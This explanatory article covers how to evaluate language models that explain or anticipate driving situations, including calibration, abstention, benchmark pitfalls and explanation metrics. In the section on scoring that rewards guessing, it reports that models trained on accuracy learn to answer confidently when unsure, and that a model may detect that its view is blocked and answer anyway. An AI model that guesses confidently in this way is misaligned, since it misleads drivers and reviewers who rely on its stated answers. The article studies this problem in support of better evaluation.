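# Evaluating calibration and abstention in language models that explain or anticipate driving situations

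## What do language models do in driving, and who relies on them?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. Developers have extended such models to images, and several companies and laboratories now train them on recordings from vehicles. The resulting models can describe a traffic scene, give a reason for what a car has just done, or warn of what may happen next. People act on this text or speech. For example, a driver might brake, a passenger might decide not to worry, or an engineer might change the software.

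Evaluating a model's text output is separate from evaluating the driving. A car can brake at the right moment while the model gives a false reason for it, and a correct warning can come too late to use. So an evaluation has to cover the text, the model's confidence in it, what the model does when the cameras miss something important, and whether the text helps the person who receives it.

### From camera frames to text, and to a path

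A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video along with text and answers in text. Software cuts each camera frame into small patches, and a network called a vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers that roughly represents what it shows, such as the edge of a kerb, part of a wheel or a red lamp. The system converts the question into numbers too, one piece of a word at a time. The language model processes both sets of numbers as a single sequence and computes, for every word piece in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If a driver asks whether the light ahead is green, the model computes probabilities for "yes" and "no", but the driver hears only the chosen word and not how probable it was.

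A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same frames can produce different sentences on different runs unless the developer fixes the random numbers in advance. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super, its large driving model, sets the temperature to 0.6 for a driving plan and 0.1 for a question about the scene, and it fixes the random numbers.

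The model may also work from very little video. The configuration that NVIDIA supplies for simulated driving uses four frames from each of four cameras, at ten frames a second, so it covers less than half a second. Those frames would not show a cyclist who disappeared behind a van two seconds earlier, though a human driver would remember her.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a VLM that also outputs a driving action or a planned path, given as a series of points. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier and smaller model than Alpamayo 2 Super, outputs 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with text such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones." In Alpamayo 2 Super, a separate component called the action expert computes the points. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path (a process called diffusion),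 guided by the language model's internal numbers. Because the text and the path both depend on the language model, they are likely to agree, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Explaining and anticipating

If a car explains, "We slowed because a cyclist is merging," anyone with the recording can check whether a cyclist was merging. It is much harder to check whether the car slowed because of the cyclist, since it might have slowed for a red light further on and would have looked the same from outside. In June 2026 NVIDIA demonstrated a Mercedes-Benz CLA that gave reasons of this kind in real time. *Kendi kendine düşünen araçlar geliyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the examples of slowing for a pedestrian and keeping a safe distance because the vehicle ahead was overtaking.

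"A child may step out from behind the bus" is an anticipation because no child is visible. If none appears, the warning was not necessarily wrong, and if one does, a single hit is weak evidence of skill. We can distinguish sensible warnings from a habit of warning at every bus only by counting outcomes over many buses. A warning must also come before the child is in the road to be useful, whereas an explanation often has no such deadline and can still help an engineer a week later. The time between a warning and the event it warns of is the *lead time*.

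### Four people and the time they have

The *operator* is anyone who acts on the output while the vehicle is on the road: a driver, a safety driver supervising a test vehicle, a passenger, or a remote assistant. Engineers use the same output later, under very different conditions.

Of the people who rely on these explanations, drivers have the least time to use them, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) sorts explanations by how quickly they have to arrive: within milliseconds for a sudden obstacle, within seconds for a pedestrian or a stop sign, within minutes for a change of route, and after the trip for everything else. It cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers had either four or seven seconds to take over from the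 automation. Drivers reacted faster when they had only four seconds, but they handled the takeover worse.

A driver can respond to a message by braking, steering or taking control, but a spoken acknowledgement does not show that the driver will do any of these well. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may just be cooperating. Feng distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car, because these develop at different speeds.

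An explanation can show a safety driver an error they could not otherwise see. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 and accelerated. A driver would not have known why the car was speeding up. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a message on the display such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have given the driver a reason to step in.

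A passenger in a driverless taxi can choose the destination, ask what is going on and object to the driving style, but Feng points out that the passenger has no duty to take over. The car may have a stop button, but otherwise an explanation mostly changes what the passenger believes about the car. A fluent wrong explanation can change those beliefs as effectively as a correct one.

A remote assistant works in an operations centre and advises a driverless vehicle when it cannot handle a situation, such as a lane blocked by a delivery van. The vehicle has often stopped already, so the assistant may have more time than a driver would. But a driver who doubts the model's description can look through the windscreen, while the assistant has only the video that the vehicle transmits. If the model's summary leaves out a person standing beside the van, the assistant may never find out.

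An engineer reviewing a recording can stop, rewind and compare. NVIDIA recommends using its model's explanations to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Accident investigators also work from recorded evidence. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss an unoccupied car that hits a girl with no witnesses, and suggest that a log pairing each action with its explanation may be the best evidence available. Such a log is useful only if its explanations accurately describe what the software did.

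### What exists in 2026

The largest openly available model of this kind is probably Alpamayo 2 Super. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* dates its release to 4 August 2026. The model has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), with 32 billion in the language model that interprets the scene and 2 billion in the action expert. It accepts video from up to seven cameras, which together cover every direction around the car.

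NVIDIA lists five outputs for the model. It plans a path, writes out the reasoning behind a decision (which the company calls a "chain of causation"), and names the intended action in a word or two, such as yield or stop (a "meta-action"). It also answers questions about the scene, drawing boxes around the objects it refers to, and writes explanations for recorded clips so that developers can train other models on them. NVIDIA reports that the model leads LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving video.

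None of this text goes straight to a driver. Alpamayo 2 Super is a tool for developers, under a licence that permits commercial use. NVIDIA intends it to run in data centres, where it can help train smaller models that fit into a car. The company published one such model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), by Marco Pavone and Boris Ivanovic, says that it has a language model of 2 billion parameters and runs on the company's in-car computer. To save computation, it writes out its reasoning only when needed, so there may be no explanation to evaluate on an ordinary stretch of road. The post gives a time of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to path, but this figure deserves some caution because it appears in an AI-generated summary at the top.

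DriveMCP (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) is a research prototype with a different aim, advising a human driver. It uses an existing VLM called DriveLM to read signs and other cues from the camera. A parser turns DriveLM's sentences into entries such as "speed limit: 80 km/h", each with a confidence score and a note of its source. Separate services then look up the country's traffic rules, estimate how slippery the road is, and read the car's fault codes. The driver gets a short instruction, such as "slow to 60 km/h", and optionally a reason, such as "gantry limit updated; heavy rain reduces traction". The driver can also ask questions like "Are we in mph now?"

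A final component decides whether the system speaks or intervenes in the driving. It permits intervention only when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a computed minimum, and otherwise it speaks. The rule does not allow the system to stay silent, although a short-term memory suppresses repeated messages. When the confidence score for a sign is low, the system advises the driver to slow down and queries the rules service for the applicable limit.

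Nadiri and colleagues tested DriveMCP only in a simulator, CARLA. It produced advice in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 seconds when they queried DriveLM directly. Traffic violations fell from around one per 10 km to 0.2 or 0.3. The response times don't include speaking the advice aloud, which takes additional time. They leave distraction and overreliance, which would have to be studied with real drivers over long journeys, to future work.

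The products that people can already use explain or anticipate driving situations less than their names suggest. Gemini, Google's language model, became a built-in assistant for several car brands in April 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just got a major upgrade for your car* describes an update that draws on the driver's email, calendar and photos, for example to find a flight gate. The uses it describes do not include explaining the traffic.

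Google and Volvo demonstrated a closer example at a developer event in May 2026, where Gemini interpreted road signs, lane markings and parking restrictions through the camera of a Volvo EX60, according to Gadget's *Hey Google, can I park here?* (2026). Sharma's *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars* reported in July 2026 that the feature was experimental, that the car had not begun shipping, and that Gemini receives the camera image only after the driver invokes it. This protects privacy, but it also means the feature cannot warn of a hazard the driver hasn't asked about. 24.KG's *Google встроила нейросеть Gemini в камеру электромобиля*, a second-hand account from Kyrgyzstan, also describes a noticeable delay and a spoken reply with no picture on the screen.

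In China, the carmaker Li Auto began sending VLA 2.0, a vision-language-action model, to nearly one million users on 10 September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes a driver giving Li Auto's VLA commands such as "drive slower", which the car obeys. The software also responds to anticipated hazards by braking, for example by slowing before a tunnel in case a vehicle suddenly appears. In all these accounts, hazard warnings that a language model composes for ordinary drivers are still found only in prototypes.

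### The terms an evaluation needs

*Confidence* is the probability that a model attaches to its answer. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in words or figures, as in "I am 90% sure the light is green". An engineer can also compute internal confidence from numbers inside the network, such as those for "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether the light is green. For the same light, the internal confidence may be 60%.

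*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model outputs "that car will pull out, 80%" on a hundred occasions and the car pulls out on about eighty of them, the model is well calibrated. If the car pulls out on only fifty, the model is overconfident, and a driver who takes the figure at face value will brake too often. DriveMCP acts on its confidence scores, but none of the metrics that Nadiri and colleagues list would show whether those scores match how often its sign readings are right.

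*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reads 70% of speed-limit signs correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every reading is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the driver decide which sign to check. A model with good discrimination would assign high confidence to a clean sign and low confidence to one it misread in the glare.

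*Abstention* means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. If a lorry hides a pedestrian crossing and the driver asks whether anyone is on it, the right answer is that the camera does not show the crossing. The images lack *evidence sufficiency*, meaning they do not contain what is needed to justify an answer, however capable the model is. DriveMCP's advice to slow down when a sign is doubtful is a substitute for abstention, but slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway with traffic close behind.

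*Grounding* ties a statement to the part of the image that supports it. When three cyclists are in view, a box around one of them shows a reviewer which one the sentence "a cyclist is merging" refers to, but not whether that cyclist was a reason the car braked. NVIDIA also suggests automated checks that flag a missing box.

That is a question of *faithfulness*, meaning whether an explanation gives the actual cause of the decision. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) built CW-Net, which explains a car's motion planner through concepts people can understand, and ran it on a real self-driving car. In *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech*, Chemello (2026) reports an incident in which the driver blamed a traffic cone for the car's behaviour, while CW-Net's output was "approaching stopped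 vehicle". A reviewer grading on plausibility alone might have accepted the driver's explanation. Kenny and colleagues claim that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful, and found that drivers who received them predicted the car's behaviour better. A faithful explanation can still contain a factual error. At the doctored speed sign, "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have been a faithful account of why the car sped up, even though the limit was 35.

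## Why can a model with high accuracy still be unsafe or useless?

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Most tests of driving models report it first because it is easy to compute and compare. But a model can score high because the set of questions is unbalanced, or without using the picture at all. Even when a score has neither problem, accuracy weights all mistakes equally and gives no credit for declining to answer when the picture shows too little.

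### When one answer is nearly always right

If 89% of the photographs in a test show a hazard, a program that always answers "hazard" will be right 89% of the time without analyzing any of them. Researchers call this figure the majority-class baseline, and a model's accuracy means little without comparison to it.

Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, tested three openly available VLMs on a set with exactly this proportion. Of the 500 photographs they chose of roads in Bangladesh, 445 showed a major hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing informally or a bus blocking the view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6 judged correctly whether there was a hazard in 88.0% to 89.2% of the photographs. The best model got 446 right, one more than the program that prints "hazard" every time would.

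The models also had to sort each scene into one of twelve categories. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the most accurate, at 38.2%, but it chose "rickshaw or easybike" for 426 of the 500 photographs. That category was correct for 205 of the 500, so choosing it every time would have scored 41%.

The models' answers about timing were worse. In 404 photographs the hazard was latent, meaning it was not yet an immediate threat. A driver would want a system that anticipates to recognise such hazards. Always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%, but the best model scored 12.4%. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never answered "latent" and was right about eight photographs.

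The severity ratings show most clearly that choosing the most accurate model can be a mistake. InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy, 61.2%, but it recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases because it rated most scenes as medium. MiniCPM-V-4.6 recognised 13 of them despite having the lowest accuracy, 49.8%, though it also rated too many other scenes as high.

These results have limits. Each photograph is a single frame, so neither the models nor the annotators could see how fast anything was moving, which affects judgements of both timing and severity. One person labelled each photograph, and two reviewers checked the full set, including their own labels. Al Maruf and colleagues therefore have no measure of how often two people would independently agree, and some answers counted as errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. They also deliberately chose difficult scenes and ran two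 of the models in compressed form to fit the available memory. But the models and the program that always prints "hazard" were scored against the same labels, and a few disputed labels would not explain a score of zero out of 58.

A more even mix of questions doesn't remove the problem, because the model may still favor one answer. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small open models on yes-or-no questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" On questions about bad weather, PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was about equally accurate when the correct answer was yes (67.8%) and when it was no (65.8%). SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right but only 43.8% of the "yes" questions, so a driver who relied on it would often be told that no action was needed when it was. Evaluators can easily detect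 this by reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions.

### Right answers without the picture

An evaluator can test whether a model uses its camera by removing the image and asking the same questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces this idea to work by Goyal and colleagues in 2017, who found that models could answer questions about photographs correctly from the text of the question alone.

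In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues applied this test to driving. They tested 12 models on their benchmark, DriveBench, which has 20,498 question-answer pairs. Of the 17 settings, one used clean images, 15 used images degraded by problems such as fog, darkness, motion blur or a failed camera, and one replaced the images with black frames.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, first about how another road user is moving and then about what the model's own car will do next.

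| | Other road user, clean image | Other road user, no image | Own car, clean image | Own car, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
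| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-4o did as well with a black frame as with a photograph. The wording of the questions partly explains this. A question might ask about the object at a certain position in the front camera's image, and anything near the middle of that image is probably a car in the same lane, going straight ahead. Also, in DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move. They rebalanced the questions for DriveBench, but a model can still default to that answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, which would explain why its score for other road users did not change at all.

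Damaged images gave a similar result. Xie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to score the written answers. On questions about the car's behaviour, people scored 69.5 with clean images and 54.1 with damaged ones. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 45.4 to 44.3, and rose to 50.0 with no image. Its driving plans scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with none. Answers that don't depend on the picture cannot get worse when the picture does, so such steady scores are not evidence that the model copes well with fog.

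Other models did depend on the picture. InternVL2's score on behaviour questions fell from 54.6 to 40.8 with damaged images and to 20.1 with none. A large fall is the better result in this test, but accuracy alone doesn't show how good that result is. Without a picture, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored 17.5% and 23.5% on the questions about other road users, worse than random guessing among three options. They may often have declined to answer, which would have been the right response, but a refusal counts as a mistake in the accuracy score.

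Later work mostly supports DriveBench. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) also describes a model that answers driving questions without using the image carefully. Gangisetty and colleagues used software to add fog, rain or snow to clear-weather photographs, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The six models they tested changed their answers in 29% of cases on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. Some answers should stay the same, since fog does not change the number of lanes, so these percentages are not error rates. But Moondream was right on 80% of questions about night scenes and only 37% of those about clear days, which is consistent with it recommending headlights and lower speeds in any conditions.

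Gangisetty and colleagues also removed the picture and asked the models to justify their answers. The models often recommended an action confidently, and at other times they refused. They also had trouble with negation. InternVL3 8B gave consistent answers to 87% of reworded questions about bad weather, but when the rewording added a "not", it was right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Five of the six models did no better than that, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B reached 73%. A driver could ask either "Is it safe to go?" or "Is it unsafe to go?", and most of these models could not reliably tell such questions apart.

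Other results suggest that models don't always guess when they have no picture. *DriveAction* (2025) presents selected cases in which GPT-4.1's answers changed when it lost visual and verbal information about the scene, but these cases can't show how often this happens. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Gemma-4-12B was allowed to abstain, and it did so on 96% of answerable questions once the images were removed. It may have abstained so often because it is newer, because the questions gave less away, or because it had the option. The models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. The test would still be flawed, though, because any model can pick up an answer that the question gives away.

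### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Suppose two assistants receive the same 1,000 questions about road scenes. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 100 wrong. Assistant B answers 800, gets 20 wrong and abstains on the other 200. A's accuracy over all 1,000 questions is 90% and B's is 78%, so A looks better. But B is right on 97.5% of the questions it answers, compared with 90% for A.

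To choose between them, we need to know how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Suppose an abstention does 1 unit of harm, an error does *k* units, and a correct answer does none. A's total harm is 100*k* and B's is 20*k* + 200, so B is better when *k* is greater than 2.5. This threshold is 2.5 because B makes 80 fewer errors than A but abstains 200 times, or 2.5 times for each error avoided.

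A third option is to have no assistant at all. This is equivalent to abstaining on every question, so the total penalty is always 1,000.

| Cost of one error (*k*) | Assistant A | Assistant B | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 220 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy over all questions corresponds to the first row, where an error is no worse than an abstention. Once the penalty for an error exceeds 10, assistant A does more harm than good, despite being right 90% of the time. Assistant B, which is more careful, does so above a penalty of 40. So a model can have high accuracy, and even abstain sensibly, but still be worse than no model if its errors are serious enough.

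The value of *k* depends on who is asking. An engineer searching recordings for scenes with cyclists can discard a wrong result in a few seconds, so *k* may be close to 1 and A would be the better tool. For a driver who asks whether anyone is on the crossing, an abstention means having to look again, while a wrong "no" could lead to someone's death. Abstaining can also hold up traffic, if a remote assistant gets no answer about a blocked lane and the vehicle has to stay where it is.

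A single value of *k* is also a simplification, because some errors are more harmful than others. B would have the same accuracy whether its 20 errors were all false reports of a pedestrian on a crossing, which would cause some needless braking, or all failures to report one, which would be dangerous. An evaluator therefore has to record the type of each error as well as the number of errors.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

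Developers also use accuracy to decide which models to build and release, so a poor measure can affect how the models behave. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models confidently state falsehoods, or "hallucinate". They compare the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, and that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and zero by declining, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1%. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the second will get a few guesses right and score higher. A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore select for guessing.

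Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but they think "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer containing false claims.

The driving benchmarks described above also give models little room to express uncertainty. Al Maruf and colleagues gave their models a form with no "cannot tell" option for timing or severity. Gangisetty and colleagues required a yes or a no and excluded unclear replies from the accuracy figure. Excluding them removes the reward for guessing, but a model could then raise its score by giving unclear replies to all the hard questions.

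Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They also tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question, so that a model could work out how confident it needed to be before answering. Under those rules, the method improved the scores of all four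 models. Without it, when an error lost three or nine times as many points as a correct answer earned, all four scored less than a program that always abstained. The result in the "no assistant" column of the table above therefore also occurs in real models, although the questions here were trivia unrelated to driving.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), written as a direct reply, disputes this account and argues that hallucination results from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In its view, changing the scoring only changes the form hallucination takes, and the remedy is a separate system that checks claims. It reports that a model kept hallucinating after the incentives to guess were gone.

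That result is less damaging than it sounds, because Kalai and colleagues expect some errors even without bad incentives. They show mathematically that a model that learns from text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. The disagreement is about whether a model can learn to decline to answer in such cases. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, so the scoring rule has some effect on their behavior, but they still scored poorly, so stating the rule was not enough.

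*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, that a model lacks the knowledge and that its training rewarded guessing, but do not separate them by experiment. The distinction matters in driving. If a lorry hides a crossing and the model answers that the crossing is empty, it may be unable to detect that the view is blocked, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Better scoring would help only in the second case.

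DriveBench hints that the second case occurs. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, for instance by referring to a snowy day, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and some models began to reply that they could not determine the answer. These models may have detected the damage all along, or the word "snowy" may have been enough to prompt a refusal, whatever was in the image.

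### What accuracy still tells an evaluator

Accuracy over all questions limits how useful a model can be, because better confidence scores cannot add correct answers. The best model in the DriveBench table answered 60% of questions about other road users correctly, compared with 93% for people. Even if it abstained on every question it would have got wrong, it would leave 40% of them unanswered.

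Accuracy can also show where a model is weak if the evaluator breaks it down by type of question. In tests by Gangisetty and colleagues, InternVL3 8B scored 80.2% overall on questions about junctions, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 78.9%. On the questions about hazards, InternVL3 scored 80.9% and Qwen only 56.6%. The hazard scores are more useful for choosing a model to warn drivers.

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,650 questions designed around this kind of breakdown. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 64.8%. It recognised the weather and lighting 92.5% of the time, but was right about special circumstances, such as roadworks or an accident, only 46.4% of the time and chose the best action 57.0% of the time. The researchers also checked, for each model, whether good scores for recognising objects and scenes correlated with good decisions. The correlations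 were mostly weak, between -0.2 and 0.2, so a high perception score is a poor guide to how well a model will choose what to do.

They also reported scores separately for about 1,600 questions from high-risk scenes. The average score was higher on these questions than on the whole set, mainly because the leading models made better decisions, while small models fell further behind. Large models may really be better at handling danger, or they may just tend to choose cautious actions, which would score well if braking or slowing down is the right answer in most dangerous scenes. Comparing the scores with those of a program that always brakes would help to settle this.

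Tang and colleagues also scored the models on 60 pairs of scenes that look almost the same. If a model is right on about half of all individual scenes, and its successes are independent of each other, it should get both scenes right in about a quarter of the pairs. A model that relies on the general look of a scene will tend to give the same answer to both, which can't be right for both when the correct actions differ. Almost every model got both scenes right less often than its accuracy on individual scenes would predict. With so few pairs, the shortfall was statistically clear for only some of the models, including the small versions of Llama and Llava.

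## How is the quality of a driving explanation measured?

Explanations are harder to score than multiple-choice answers because many different sentences can explain why a car braked. An evaluator can compare an explanation's words with a human-written sentence, ask another model whether the explanation is correct, check which object it refers to, test whether it gives the real cause of the decision, or ask people whether they prefer it. Because these methods measure different things, an explanation that does well on one can fail another.

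### Comparing words with a reference

The cheapest method uses a program to measure how much of the model's text matches a reference explanation, which a person usually writes for each scene after watching the recording. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, counts matching runs of one to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

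Suppose the reference is "The car is stopping because the light ahead is red" and the model writes "The car is stopping because the light ahead is green." Nine of the ten single words match, along with eight of the nine pairs, seven of the eight runs of three and six of the seven runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

(9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7)^(1/4) = 0.6^(1/4) ≈ 0.88

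BLEU also penalises text that is shorter than the reference, but these sentences are equally long, so the score is 88 out of 100. ROUGE-L gives 90, because nine of the ten words match in order. Suppose another model writes "We are braking for a red signal." This is true, but it shares only the word "red" with the reference. Its BLEU score is 0 and its ROUGE-L score is about 12, so an evaluator using either score would choose the model that got the colour wrong.

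Two later scores are meant to capture more of the meaning. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across all the references, so matching "roadworks" counts for more than matching "the car is". This doesn't help much with traffic lights, since "red" and "green" are both common in driving data. SPICE turns each sentence into a list of objects, properties and relations, and compares the lists. If it extracts four facts from each sentence about the light (there is a car, it is stopping, there is a light, the light has a certain colour), all but the colour match and the score is 75, because the colour counts for no more than the existence of the car.

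Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, give a real example of how far wording and correctness can diverge. Lane-keeping assist steers a car to keep it between the lane markings, but it can fail where the paint has faded or the road bends sharply. Wang and Zhou trained VLMs to warn the driver one to three seconds before such a failure and to give a reason, such as a sharp curve ahead. They tested the models on 1,000 recorded samples, 456 of which called for an alert. The table shows the results for their best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after this training.

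| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 3.57 | 71.72 |
| BLEU | 2.57 | 64.09 |
| Correct decisions to alert or not | 47.60% | 69.80% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 43.44% | 78.02% |
| Share of failures that got an alert | 49.34% | 46.71% |

ROUGE-L rose twentyfold, while accuracy rose by 22 percentage points from a level below the 54.4% that a program would score by never giving an alert. The last row is the most worrying, because the trained model missed more than half of the failures, slightly more than the untrained one. Working back from the percentages, the untrained model caught 225 of the 456 failures and raised about 290 false alarms, while the trained one caught 213 and raised about 60. The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms. This reduction matters because drivers may learn to ignore a system that is wrong more often than right.

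The low ROUGE-L score before training doesn't show that the model's reasons were bad, because the model had not yet learned how these annotators phrase things. It learned that quickly. For the two larger models, the text scores rose mostly in the first 3,000 training steps, while accuracy kept improving until between 6,000 and 9,000. The annotators wrote reasons only for the failures and labelled normal driving "No". Wang and Zhou report a single ROUGE-L figure, and if it includes the normal samples, a model could earn a perfect explanation score on those samples by writing one word. The scores measure only similarity to an annotator's sentence, though Wang and Zhou describe them as a measure of "linguistic faithfulness".

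Scores also depend on how varied the references are. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, trained an older type of network on two datasets. Software had assembled the SAX references from labels, using only 34 different words, while people had written the BDD-X references freely. The explanations scored 41.11 on BLEU with SAX and 0.33 with BDD-X. Yet when Kühn and colleagues read a selection of the SAX outputs, they did not find one perfect explanation. The same model's descriptions of what the car was doing scored lower than its explanations, at 29.57, even though the descriptions were mostly right in the better samples.

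A relative improvement is hard to interpret without the starting score. In the same paper, Kühn and colleagues changed the network and raised the score of the BDD-X explanations by a factor of 7.7, from 0.33 to 2.53 out of 100.

Researchers still use word overlap as their main evidence of quality. Ling, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DriveBLIP2*, built a model that focuses on the most important objects in a scene, and reported that this raised BLEU from 0.44 to 0.51 and ROUGE from 0.60 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had first shortened every reference explanation to a template of object, action and position. They scored both versions of the model against these shortened references, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores can't be compared with those of a team that wrote longer references for the same videos. Ling and colleagues also measured how often their system picked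 the object that annotators had marked as critical, which tests more directly whether it understood the scene.

A deeper problem with reference explanations is that their writers may not know the driver's reasons. The people who wrote the BDD-X explanations were watching recordings of someone else's driving, so they had to guess why the driver braked. A model that matches their explanations perfectly has learned to reproduce an observer's guesses.

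### Asking another model to judge

A language model can be used to match explanations that mean the same thing in different words, such as "braking for a red signal" and "stopping because the light is red". BERTScore is a simple way to do this. It compares a language model's numerical representations of words, so "braking" can partly match "stopping". But "red" and "green" also have similar representations, because they appear in similar sentences, so BERTScore can partly match them too.

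Some benchmarks use a trained model to judge answers. LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving video, was an early example in 2024. Its judge is a small language model trained on answers that people had marked right or wrong. The judge receives the question, a person's answer and the tested model's answer, but not the video, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is correct. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super leads LingoQA, but a LingoQA score measures only how often this judge accepted a model's answers.

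Evaluators check a judge by having people grade some of the same answers and measuring how well the two sets of grades agree. The result depends on whether they compare whole models or single answers. If people accept 80 of model A's 100 answers and 60 of model B's 100, and the judge accepts the same numbers, it ranks the models correctly. But for each model, the judge could have accepted 10 answers that people rejected and rejected 10 that people accepted, which would make it wrong about a fifth of the individual answers. That error rate would be tolerable for ranking models but not for deciding which explanations are safe to show a driver.

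Language-model judges also have known biases towards longer answers, answers in a style like their own, and whichever of two answers comes first. An evaluator can correct for the order bias by running each comparison twice, once in each order. A more useful check for driving is to take good explanations, change one fact in each, such as the colour of a light or the side a cyclist is on, and count how many of the false versions the judge accepts.

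A judge that reads only text may also give an answer a higher score because it sounds plausible. In DriveBench, GPT-3.5 did this with driving plans that GPT-4o had made without a picture.

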